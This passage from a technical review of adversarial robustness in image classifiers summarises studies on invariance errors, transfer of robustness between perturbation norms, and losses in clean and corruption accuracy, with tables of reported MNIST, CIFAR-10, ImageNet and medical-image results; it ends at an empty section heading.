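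The same result holds in any number of dimensions under L2 attacks. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, small random differences add up, so two samples from these classes are typically about 78 standard deviations apart. A bound computed from the samples would still be zero at a radius of 30, even though no classifier can beat guessing on new data beyond a radius of 2. Real images are far more structured, so the example is extreme, but it shows that samples can be far apart even when their classes overlap heavily.

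Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured images rather than the underlying distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because the test sets don't contain any. This argument would fail in the bell-curve example, because new samples would be just as far from the old ones. A classifier could resist attacks on a given set of samples only by memorizing them.

Training may fail to find a perfectly robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which such a classifier always exists and a learner easily reaches 100% accuracy on clean test data, and shows that neither fact means a learner can find the robust classifier from the data.

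### Models that ignore a change of class

The most direct way to find out what lies between the images is to make intermediate images and ask people what they show. If the right answer has changed but the model's answer has not, the model has made an invariance error.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues first described these errors in networks without adversarial training, and placed no limit on the size of the change. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards. It outputs class scores and a remainder that holds everything else about the image. They combined the scores for one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the photograph that supplied the remainder, but the network gave it exactly the other photograph's scores. A gradient-based attack had a similar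 effect on an ordinary ResNet.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), connected invariance errors to adversarial robustness. A constant classifier is the extreme case. No perturbation can change its answer, so it misses every real change of class. A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small L∞ perturbations, which makes the classifier very robust, but it can also remove the changes that make people read a 1 as a 4, leaving an image identical to the original.

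*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, then picked the result closest to the original. It changed the original's pixels to match that image as closely as the limit allowed. For L0 attacks, it instead grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied over only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

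Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Size | New label according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Program, L0 | about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% |
| Program, L∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, L∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits got a new label. Based on the measured gaps, a classifier could be perfectly robust at 0.3, but people would judge it wrong on about a quarter of the digits altered by hand at that size. The program's lower success rate at 0.4 shows how much these figures depend on the skill of whoever makes the changes, so the figures are lower limits on how many digits can change class.

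Tramèr and colleagues next checked whether models gave the new label on the program's successful images. At 0.3, an undefended network gave it 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that radius never gave it. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. These percentages are rough because there were only 21 successful images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The undefended network also missed many of the changes, so adversarial training is not the only cause of invariance errors. However, every robust model in the comparison did worse than the undefended network.

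As the L∞ training radius grew from 0 to 0.4 across a series of networks, ordinary robust accuracy rose and agreement with people on the altered digits fell. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Even training below 0.1 had some effect. Perturbations that small rarely turn one digit into another, so the networks are unlikely to have learned these errors directly from them. Their insensitivity seems to extend to larger changes, even though their robustness stops close to the training radius.

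Even a correct proof of robustness doesn't protect against perturbations that change the right label, because it assumes that the label stays the same. One certified model provably gives the original label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program altered at that size, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

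### How can a model learn to be too robust?

Training can succeed even when the radius is large enough to change the class. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how tidy the dataset is. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the training set contains few in-between images that would contradict the original labels. As a result, incidental regularities can predict the class and also survive large perturbations. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though it probably doesn't for handwriting in general.

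In the mathematical version, one input value defines the true class and flips if an attacker moves it by more than 0.5. A second value has no real connection to the class, but it matches the class in almost all of the cleaned-up training data and takes a change of 1 to flip. A model that uses only the second value, and so ignores the one that defines the class, has nearly perfect robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99.

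This suggests adding variety to the data. When Tramèr and colleagues randomly rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, high robust accuracy became harder to reach at large radii. The models also agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did so less often than an undefended network.

### How much of the failure at 8/255 and 16/255 is unavoidable?

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation ranges around the dataset's images don't overlap between classes below a radius of 27/255, so overlap forces no errors at 8/255 or 16/255. It also doesn't force the loss of clean accuracy from training at 16/255, since that would require a radius of 54/255. On SVHN, the ranges around the closest images of different classes already overlap at 12/255, but a few such pairs would have little effect on the overall error.

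Overlap between images outside the dataset could still matter, because a network has to generalize to new images. But at 8/255, it can make at most a quarter of the test images impossible to classify robustly, because the best model in Bunzel's survey has 75.28% robust accuracy at that radius. That quarter includes the 6% that the model gets wrong without any attack. Earlier models failed on more than half of the images, so most of their errors were avoidable. Human vision also copes with small perturbations, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* points out, so the unavoidable share is probably much smaller than a quarter.

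At 16/255, the evidence is less clear. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which an L∞ pattern of this size made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size has no such effect. They also cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Some images may therefore change class at 16/255, as Addepalli and colleagues suggested with their frog and deer, but these results don't show how many.

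The MNIST results suggest that perturbations can often change the class of an image without lowering robust accuracy as it is usually measured. At a radius of 0.4, a person with an image editor could change the class of 88% of digits, yet Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network to 90% robust accuracy at that radius. The usual test keeps the original labels, so a model scores well if its prediction stays the same even when the class changes. This may be harder to achieve on CIFAR-10, whose images are much less tidy. Still, in experiments by Addepalli and colleagues, some training methods did much better than others at 16/255 on the same images and labels. Changes of class may explain part of the failure at 16/255, but nobody has shown that they explain most of it.

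A radius of 32/255 is harder to justify. At that size, the perturbations allowed for some CIFAR-10 images of different classes overlap, so the same altered image would need two different labels. Tramèr and colleagues also cite perturbations of that size that gradually turn an image of one class into an image of another. A model with higher robust accuracy at 32/255 could therefore be worse at recognizing what the altered images show.

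## Does robustness carry over to kinds of attack not used in training?

An attacker can use a different kind of perturbation from the one the defender trained on. If a model was trained on L∞ perturbations, for example, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel a little, or bend the image without adding noise. Whether the model's robustness still helps depends on both the kind and size of the new attack, so tests at a single size can mislead.

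### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested many sizes of several kinds of attack. On 100 of ImageNet's classes, they trained many copies of the network ResNet-50, each against one kind of attack up to one maximum size. They then tested every copy against 32 attacks of five types. Three types used the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. The other two were less common:

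- A JPEG attack changes the image in the coordinates that JPEG compression uses, which describe wave patterns instead of single pixels. Its size is the largest change to any one coordinate.
- An elastic attack shifts parts of the image smoothly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it. Its size limits how far points can move, in pixels.

Within each attack type, the perturbation sizes doubled at each step, from 1/255 to 32/255 for L∞ attacks and from 0.25 to 16 for elastic attacks. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification, so the accuracies are higher than in the usual test.

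Training against elastic distortions transferred poorly. At training sizes of 4 or more, it generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of size 4 or more and lowered it against every other type. Comparing a weak elastic attack with a strong attack of another type can't explain these opposite effects. Kang and colleagues present the loss of accuracy as a downside of increasing the elastic training size. A model with this loss can still be more robust than an undefended one.

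L2 training transferred well to other kinds of attack. Compared with L∞ training at sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, L2 training at matched sizes gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. One likely reason is that the L2 limits were generous. The largest was 4,800, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so this limit allows every L∞ perturbation up to about 12/255, as well as larger changes concentrated in fewer pixels that an L∞ limit of 16/255 forbids.

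### Two rules for choosing sizes

Kang and colleagues recommend testing each kind of attack over a range of sizes. They suggest starting at a size where adversarial training barely affects clean accuracy and ending at one where the attack either greatly reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained models or alters the images enough to confuse people.

They then broke these rules on purpose, leaving out the small sizes of the L1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large sizes of the L∞ and L2 attacks. L1 then looked like a stronger attack than L∞, L2 or JPEG, but only because its weak versions were missing. Training on other attacks also seemed to give almost no protection against elastic distortions, although in the full results it does protect against weak ones.

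Someone who tests only a strong elastic attack could therefore conclude that robustness doesn't transfer, while someone who tests only a weak one could conclude that it does.

### Why one norm can require different features from another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that on some data no model can resist two kinds of attack at once. In this data, each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong value and *d* weak values. The strong value equals the label with a fixed probability and is its opposite otherwise. Each weak value is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

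Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, η is 0.03, and the strong value is right 95% of the time. The sum of the weak values then averages 300 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is almost always right. Here is the accuracy of two simple classifiers:

| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞ attack of 0.06 | L1 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong value | 95% | 95% | 0% |
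| The sum of the weak values | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The L∞ attacker can move every weak value by 0.06, which shifts their sum by 600 and reverses its sign, but it can't turn a strong value of 1 into −1. The L1 attacker can reverse the strong value but can shift the sum of the weak values by only 2.

Combining the two kinds of value doesn't help. Suppose the label is +1 and the L∞ attacker lowers every weak value by 2η. The strong value still looks like class +1, but the weak values now look exactly like class −1. Now suppose the label is −1 and the L1 attacker reverses the strong value. Again, the strong value looks like class +1 and the weak values look like class −1. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies against the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, which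 is an average of 50%, and a constant classifier already achieves that.

The conflict depends on the sizes of the perturbations. With an L1 limit below 1, the attacker can't change the sign of the strong value, and the classifier that uses it withstands both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also prove a nearly identical limit on robustness for L∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong value among the weak ones. They warn that real data are much more complicated than these examples. Still, the linear model that told 3s from 7s showed a similar conflict between L∞ and L0 attacks.

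### What does training on several norms cost?

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against several attacks at once. Their "max" version runs every attack on each image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. Here are the MNIST results, in percent, on 1,000 test images. The last column counts an image only if the model withstands all three attacks.

| Training | L∞ 0.3 | L1 10 | L2 2 | All three |
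|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three (max) | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

If gaining robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to another, a single model could match each specialist and withstand all three attacks on up to 71.8% of images, the lowest of the specialists' own scores. The combined model's score is about 19 points lower than that.

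On CIFAR-10, the cost was smaller. The L1 limit was about 7.8, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean | L∞ 4/255 | L1 7.8 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both (max) | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The combined model scores about five points lower against L∞ attacks, and about four points lower against L1 attacks, than a model trained on that attack alone. Training on L1 attacks protects against L∞ attacks much more than training on L∞ attacks protects against L1 attacks. But on MNIST, L1 training gives no protection against L∞ attacks, so neither norm is better to train on for every dataset.

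Computing time increases in proportion to the number of attacks. The combined CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they had enough capacity to fit both attacks, but they didn't generalize as well to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorize more when they can't find features that resist both attacks.

Even a model trained on two attacks may fail when an attacker mixes them. One CIFAR-10 model withstood both L∞ attacks and rotations on 65.7% of images, but on only 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ perturbation. On MNIST, the same kind of mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ and L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) found that mixtures also affect ordinary networks, with adversarial stickers reducing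 accuracy far more on noisy images.

### Early tests on MNIST

The first L∞-trained MNIST model tested in this way was the one Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations of up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked it with a method that keeps the L1 and L2 sizes of the perturbation small but sets no L∞ limit. They computed adversarial examples on three undefended networks and tested them on the trained model. With one setting, 94.5% of the examples fooled it. The perturbations had an average L1 size of 34, compared with 270 for PGD perturbations that fooled the model almost every time.

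These results show that the model is vulnerable outside its L∞ limit, but not that it is more vulnerable than an undefended model, because Sharma and Chen didn't measure how large a perturbation an undefended model would withstand. The perturbations were also fairly large, with an average L2 size of 4.2.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, made the missing comparison by running many attacks on the same trained model and on an undefended network. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation. For L0, the main attack adds black and white specks to the image until the model misclassifies it, then restores as many pixels as it can while the image stays misclassified.

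| Measure | Undefended | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, L∞ limit of 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| Accuracy, L2 limit of 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| Accuracy, L0 limit of 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |
| Median L2 size needed to cause an error | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Median number of pixels needed | 9 | 4 |

The trained model is clearly worse than the undefended one against L0 attacks and somewhat better against L2 attacks. Schott and colleagues write that the trained model's adversarial perturbations are as small as an undefended network's in both norms, which overstates its L0 robustness and slightly understates its L2 robustness.

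The model's L2 robustness is still poor given that it was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 produces an L2 change of 8.4, yet an L2 attack of size 1.5 defeats the model on most images.

Tramèr and Boneh found that three filters in the trained network's first layer each had one large weight and responded only to pixels brighter than about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack of 0.3 can't brighten them enough to activate these filters, but an attack that turns one pixel white can.

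Thresholds alone probably don't explain the weakness to L0 attacks. Schott and colleagues also tested a network that rounds every pixel to black or white but has no adversarial training. Its accuracy with 12 pixels changed was 38%, twice that of the undefended network. Their own method learns to generate digits of each class and picks the class that best explains the image. With the same rounding added, it had 82% accuracy against L0 attacks and 77% against L∞ attacks. On MNIST, a model can therefore resist L∞ attacks without becoming fragile to changes in a few pixels.

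### How the choice of attack can reverse the comparison

The thresholds also make the trained model hard to test. A black pixel has no effect on an inactive filter until it passes the threshold, so the loss gradient can't tell the attacker which pixels to brighten. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though successful perturbations exist, a problem known as gradient masking. Attacks that only observe the model's answers avoid it. Tramèr and Boneh measured these accuracies on MNIST, in percent:

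| Attack | Undefended | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| L1, gradient-based (SLIDE) | 13.0 | 66.9 |
| L1, gradient-free (Pointwise) | 72.1 | 15.0 |
| L1, worst of all attacks | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| L2, gradient-based (PGD) | 11.0 | 78.1 |
| L2, gradient-free (Boundary) | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| L2, worst of all attacks | 8.5 | 11.3 |

The adversarially trained model looks far more robust to L1 and L2 attacks than the undefended one when tested only with gradient-based attacks, but far less robust when tested only with gradient-free attacks. When the attacker uses whichever attack works on each image, the two models are nearly equal, with a difference for L1 of three images out of 1,000.

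This problem affected the original tests too. Mądry and colleagues reported that a typical L2 perturbation had to be larger than 5 to fool their MNIST model, but Schott and colleagues fooled it with a typical perturbation of only 1.4, using a gradient-free attack.

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues wrote that the trained MNIST model does worse than an equivalent undefended one when the attacker has slightly more freedom. They gave no MNIST measurements for this, but cited earlier papers that added a constant to every pixel, rotated images before attacking them, or flipped five pixels at random. They also cited Sharma and Chen for a further weakness, but that experiment didn't include an undefended model for comparison. Measurements by Schott and colleagues support Galloway's claim for L0 attacks but contradict it for L2 attacks.

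### Was weight decay really better on CIFAR-10?

Galloway and colleagues did run their own tests on CIFAR-10. They compared three networks:

- a small network with four layers and about 185,000 weights, trained with weight decay;
- the adversarially trained wide network of Mądry and colleagues, with 32 layers and over 200 times as many weights;
- an undefended copy of that wide network.

The main L0 test swapped randomly chosen pixel values within each image, treating the three colour channels separately. With 26% of the values swapped, the small network had 63.1% accuracy. The adversarially trained network did much worse, at 31.7%, but was still about twice as accurate as an undefended network with the same architecture, which had 15.4%.

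The ranking of the three networks also depends on how many values are swapped. The small network overtook the undefended network when about 5% of values were swapped, and the adversarially trained network when about 11% were. Between those points, the adversarially trained network did best.

The small network differs from the wide one in depth, size, optimizer and data augmentation, and its training used softened labels, so its lead can't be credited to weight decay alone. It also seems to have had adversarial training itself. The paper describes 50 epochs of ordinary training followed by 200 epochs on PGD examples at 8/255, and then defines the small networks, with and without weight decay, as the ones trained this way. The abstract also describes one small model that combines weight decay with adversarial training. The test is therefore poor evidence that weight decay is better than adversarial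 training.

Comparisons between networks of the same architecture are more informative. Adding weight decay to the small network improved its accuracy at every proportion of swapped values, and adversarial training doubled the wide network's accuracy when 26% of the values were swapped.

Random swaps are also closer to noise than to an attack, because they aren't chosen to do the most harm. Galloway and colleagues therefore tried an L0 attack that uses gradients to choose which values to set to the maximum. When it could change 1% of the values, it succeeded in 33% of attempts against the adversarially trained network and 20% against the small one. That test started from only ten images. With 100, the rates were 28.4% and 26.9%, so the small network's advantage almost disappeared.

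Against L∞ attacks, the adversarially trained wide network did better up to a size of about 40/255, and the small one did better above that. At such sizes, the attacker can make some images of different classes identical. The attack was also weak there because it took 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move a value by at most 40/255 from its random starting point and couldn't cover the whole allowed region.

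Galloway and colleagues also started from random noise and altered it in one step to make the network classify it as a chosen class. The wide network was more than twice as confident as the small one about these meaningless images. They did not report this test for the undefended version, so the result doesn't show whether adversarial training caused the overconfidence.

### Unseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

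*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses the term "unforeseen robustness" for resistance to attacks that the defender doesn't know about.

The same paper lists several remedies, all of them changes to training, such as adding a penalty that favours models that generalize to new attacks.

Recent tests show that robustness from L∞ training can transfer well to an unseen kind of attack when the perturbation is small. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack in two norms. Their own method, Generalist, trains a separate copy of the network for each norm and regularly averages the copies' weights. All figures are in percent.

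| Training | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| L∞ and L2, average loss | 85.6 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| Generalist, L∞ and L2 | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 |

The network trained only on L∞ attacks does better against the unseen L2 attack than against the attack it trained on. On L2, it is eight points behind Generalist but slightly ahead of two other methods designed for several norms, which scored 55.6% and 55.7%. The gap to Generalist is larger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the network scored 26.9% and Generalist scored 38.3%.

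The small size of the perturbations probably explains much of this success. An L2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by much less than the L∞ training limit allows. Many of the "unseen" perturbations therefore resemble ones used in training. The paper's ImageNet test is even easier, because its L2 limit is about 0.25, while the usual limit is 3.

Other recent tests concern purification, in which a separate model cleans the image before a classifier processes it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification works well against unseen kinds of attack, while adversarial training works better against different attacks within the same limit. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), ADBM, a purifier fine-tuned on L∞ attacks, reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L1 attacks of size 12 and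 63.3% against L2 attacks of size 1. DiffPure, an earlier purifier without that fine-tuning, reached 44.3% and 60.8%. The two purifiers also differ in other ways, but these results give no sign that preparing for L∞ attacks weakened the defence against other norms.

### How often is a trained model worse than an undefended one?

Robustness fails to transfer if a model does much worse against a new attack than a model trained on that attack does. This usually happened in the 2019 experiments. On MNIST, the model trained on L∞ attacks had about 12% accuracy against L1 attacks, while the model trained on L1 attacks had 78.5%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 16.4% and 66.2%.

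The claim that L∞-trained networks do worse than an undefended model is stronger, and testing it requires comparing the two directly. Here are the available comparisons, in percent. The L∞-trained networks' figures for rotations and shifts are calculated from the averages that Tramèr and Boneh report.

| Source | Unseen attack | Undefended | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | MNIST, L0, 12 pixels | 19 | 0 |
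| Schott and colleagues | MNIST, L2 1.5 | 8 | 35 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST, L1 10 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST, L2 2 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST, rotations and shifts | 0.0 | about 0 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10, L1 7.8 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts | 5.9 | about 9 |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 26% of values swapped | 15.4 | 31.7 |

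The adversarially trained network is clearly worse in one of the eight comparisons, the L0 attack on MNIST. Two are effectively ties, and it does better in the other five, though sometimes only by a few points. Adversarial training also makes the linear model more vulnerable to the few-pixel attack, though the pixels targeted in that attack came from other models.

These counts may understate how often adversarial training does harm, because most of the attacks left the undefended network with little or no accuracy, so the trained network could hardly do worse. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network has higher clean accuracy, so it is more accurate against any sufficiently weak attack, whatever its norm. The L0 result on MNIST is more serious, because the trained network was less accurate even under an attack that made the undefended one misclassify four images out of five.

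## What else gets worse as the training radius grows?

A larger training radius also changes how a model handles unattacked inputs. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls with every increase in the radius. Networks trained on L2 attacks rely increasingly on image backgrounds, and the gap between easy and hard classes widens. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on noisy or blurred images rises until the radius reaches about 2/255, then declines.

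### Why clean accuracy may have to fall

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that some data force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. Each example in its data has one strong value, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak values, whose sum is almost always right unless a large enough L∞ attack reverses them. Tramèr and Boneh's proof about two norms uses the same kind of data.

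Consider a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The strong value is wrong in 5% of examples, and the classifier errs on only 1%, so it gets at least four-fifths of that 5% right. It can do so only by following the weak values. The attacker now takes an example whose strong value is right and reverses the weak values. The result looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong value is wrong. In at least four-fifths of such cases, the classifier again follows the weak values, and this time the answer is wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong value is right with probability *p* and the clean error rate is δ,

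$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong value has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training leads a linear classifier to that solution.

The same data show how the loss of clean accuracy can depend on the radius. With the numbers from the earlier example, the sum of the weak values is right 99.9% of the time without an attack, 97.7% under an attack of 0.01 and 84% under an attack of 0.02. The strong value is right 95% of the time in all three cases. A model limited to one of the two should switch to the strong value at a radius of about 0.014, which would lower its clean accuracy from 99.9% to 95%.

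Accuracy and robustness may be compatible on real images. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on the images in the dataset. Tsipras and colleagues point out that even if such a classifier exists, today's models may get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns, and they lose that part when adversarial training makes the patterns useless.

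The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. In experiments with L2 attacks, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, because the perturbed images served as extra data. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. On the full datasets, clean accuracy fell as the radius increased.

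### How much clean accuracy is lost?

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, list the clean accuracy of ImageNet networks trained with the same settings at different radii. These are the results for L∞ training, in percent:

| Training radius | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 69.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
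| 0.5/255 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| 1/255 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 74.7 |
| 2/255 | 59.6 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| 4/255 | 52.5 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| 8/255 | 42.1 | 54.5 | 60.8 |

Every increase in the radius lowers the accuracy of every network, and the same is true of L2 training at radii from 0.25 to 5. Larger networks lose less accuracy. At 8/255, ResNet18 loses 28 points and the wide network loses 16. Even the smallest radius in the table, half of one 8-bit step, lowers ResNet18's accuracy by almost four points.

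For CIFAR-10, Sridhar and colleagues give two conflicting lists of clean accuracies for the same ResNet18 models. The first list, used in the earlier comparison of training radii, gives 88.3% after training at 1/255 and 83.5% after training at 12/255. The second gives 92.3% and 76.5%. The lists agree for four of the thirteen models and differ by a whole number of percentage points for the other nine, so they can't be separate measurements, and at least one contains errors.

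The second list is more plausible, because if the first were right, the model trained at 1/255 would be more accurate on artificially brightened images (90.6%) than on clean ones. The second list also fits the robust accuracies, which suggested a clean accuracy of about 77% at 12/255. In that list, clean accuracy falls at every step from 1/255 to 12/255, for a total drop of 16 percentage points.

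More data and larger models can make the loss much smaller, as with the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on millions of generated images.

### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether networks use fragile patterns in five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each training image that a network classified correctly, they picked a random class, perturbed the image by up to 4/255 until the network predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a specialist, the resulting dataset would look like the original with wrong labels.

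A second network was trained only on these images and tested on ordinary images with their true labels. Its accuracy was 59% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The labels matched nothing in the training images except the tiny perturbations, so patterns of that size must carry real information about the class.

Adversarial training discourages networks from using such patterns. At a radius of 4/255, it lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue slides. Training at 8/255 lowered it slightly further on every dataset. The baseline is fair because the undefended networks had the same architecture and a comparable hyperparameter search.

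### Game-playing agents

An attacker can also target an agent that plays a video game or controls a robot by altering what the agent observes without changing the actual situation. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that robustness doesn't inherently reduce the agent's reward if the allowed perturbations never make one situation look like another that calls for a different action. Under that condition, the strategy that earns the most reward without an attack is also the most robust one. They argue that exceptions to the condition are very rare in complex tasks.

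Like Yang and colleagues' result for images, this result proves that a good solution exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy at larger radii, because the attacker can make more situations look like ones that call for a different action. Li and colleagues attribute ordinary agents' fragility to training that reduces the average error in the agent's estimates of future reward, whereas robustness requires reducing the largest error. They report that their training methods based on this idea improved performance both with and without attacks.

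### Noise, blur and fog

Weather, poor cameras and file compression also degrade images, without any intent to mislead. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 such corruptions. Sridhar and colleagues tested their whole series of models on it. Here are some of the ResNet18 accuracies, in percent:

| Corruption | Undefended | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
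| Gaussian noise | 51.3 | 80.6 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| Glass blur | 46.5 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 71.5 |
| JPEG compression | 72.0 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 86.7 | 81.8 | 75.1 |
| Brightness | 82.0 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Fog | 73.2 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| Contrast | 57.7 | 59.2 | 53.9 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Average of all 19 | 66.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 69.4 |

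Average accuracy peaked at a radius of 2/255, and a WideResNet also did best there of the six radii tested. Sridhar and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2021 study by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in which models trained at 1/255 handled corruptions better than those trained at 8/255.

The 16-point gain over the undefended model is much less certain, because that model is the same weak baseline used in the earlier comparison. Its training ended before the schedule's first cut in the learning rate. The published settings also don't list data augmentation, so the two kinds of training may have differed there too. Comparisons among the adversarially trained models are safer, because those models shared all settings except the radius.

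Most of the decline after the peak seems to come from the general loss of accuracy. If we use the more plausible list of clean accuracies, the gap in accuracy between clean and corrupted images narrows from about 10 points at 2/255 to 7 points at 12/255. Models trained at large radii are worse at recognizing both clean and corrupted images, but on average corruption doesn't lower their accuracy by more.

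Fog and low contrast are exceptions. The ResNet18 trained at 2/255 already does worse on both than the undefended model, which is itself a weak baseline. When trained at 12/255, it is 20 points worse on fog and 18 points worse on contrast. Both corruptions shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of an image, so a model that has learned to ignore small differences may ignore much of what remains. The experiment did not test this explanation.

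Sridhar and colleagues offer a different explanation for the overall pattern. In networks trained at small radii, the average input to the last layer's units lies further from zero, so a corruption should be less likely to switch a unit on or off. They compared averages and did not count how often units switched, so their evidence is only correlational.

The best radius also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images stayed at a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell at every radius, so adversarial training brought no clear benefit, even at small radii. But on the medical images, training at 4/255 raised accuracy under corruption on four of the five datasets. For retinal scans, it rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. Mouton and colleagues caution that they did not train any network to handle these corruptions, and that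 doing so might have narrowed the gap.

### Recordings of birdsong

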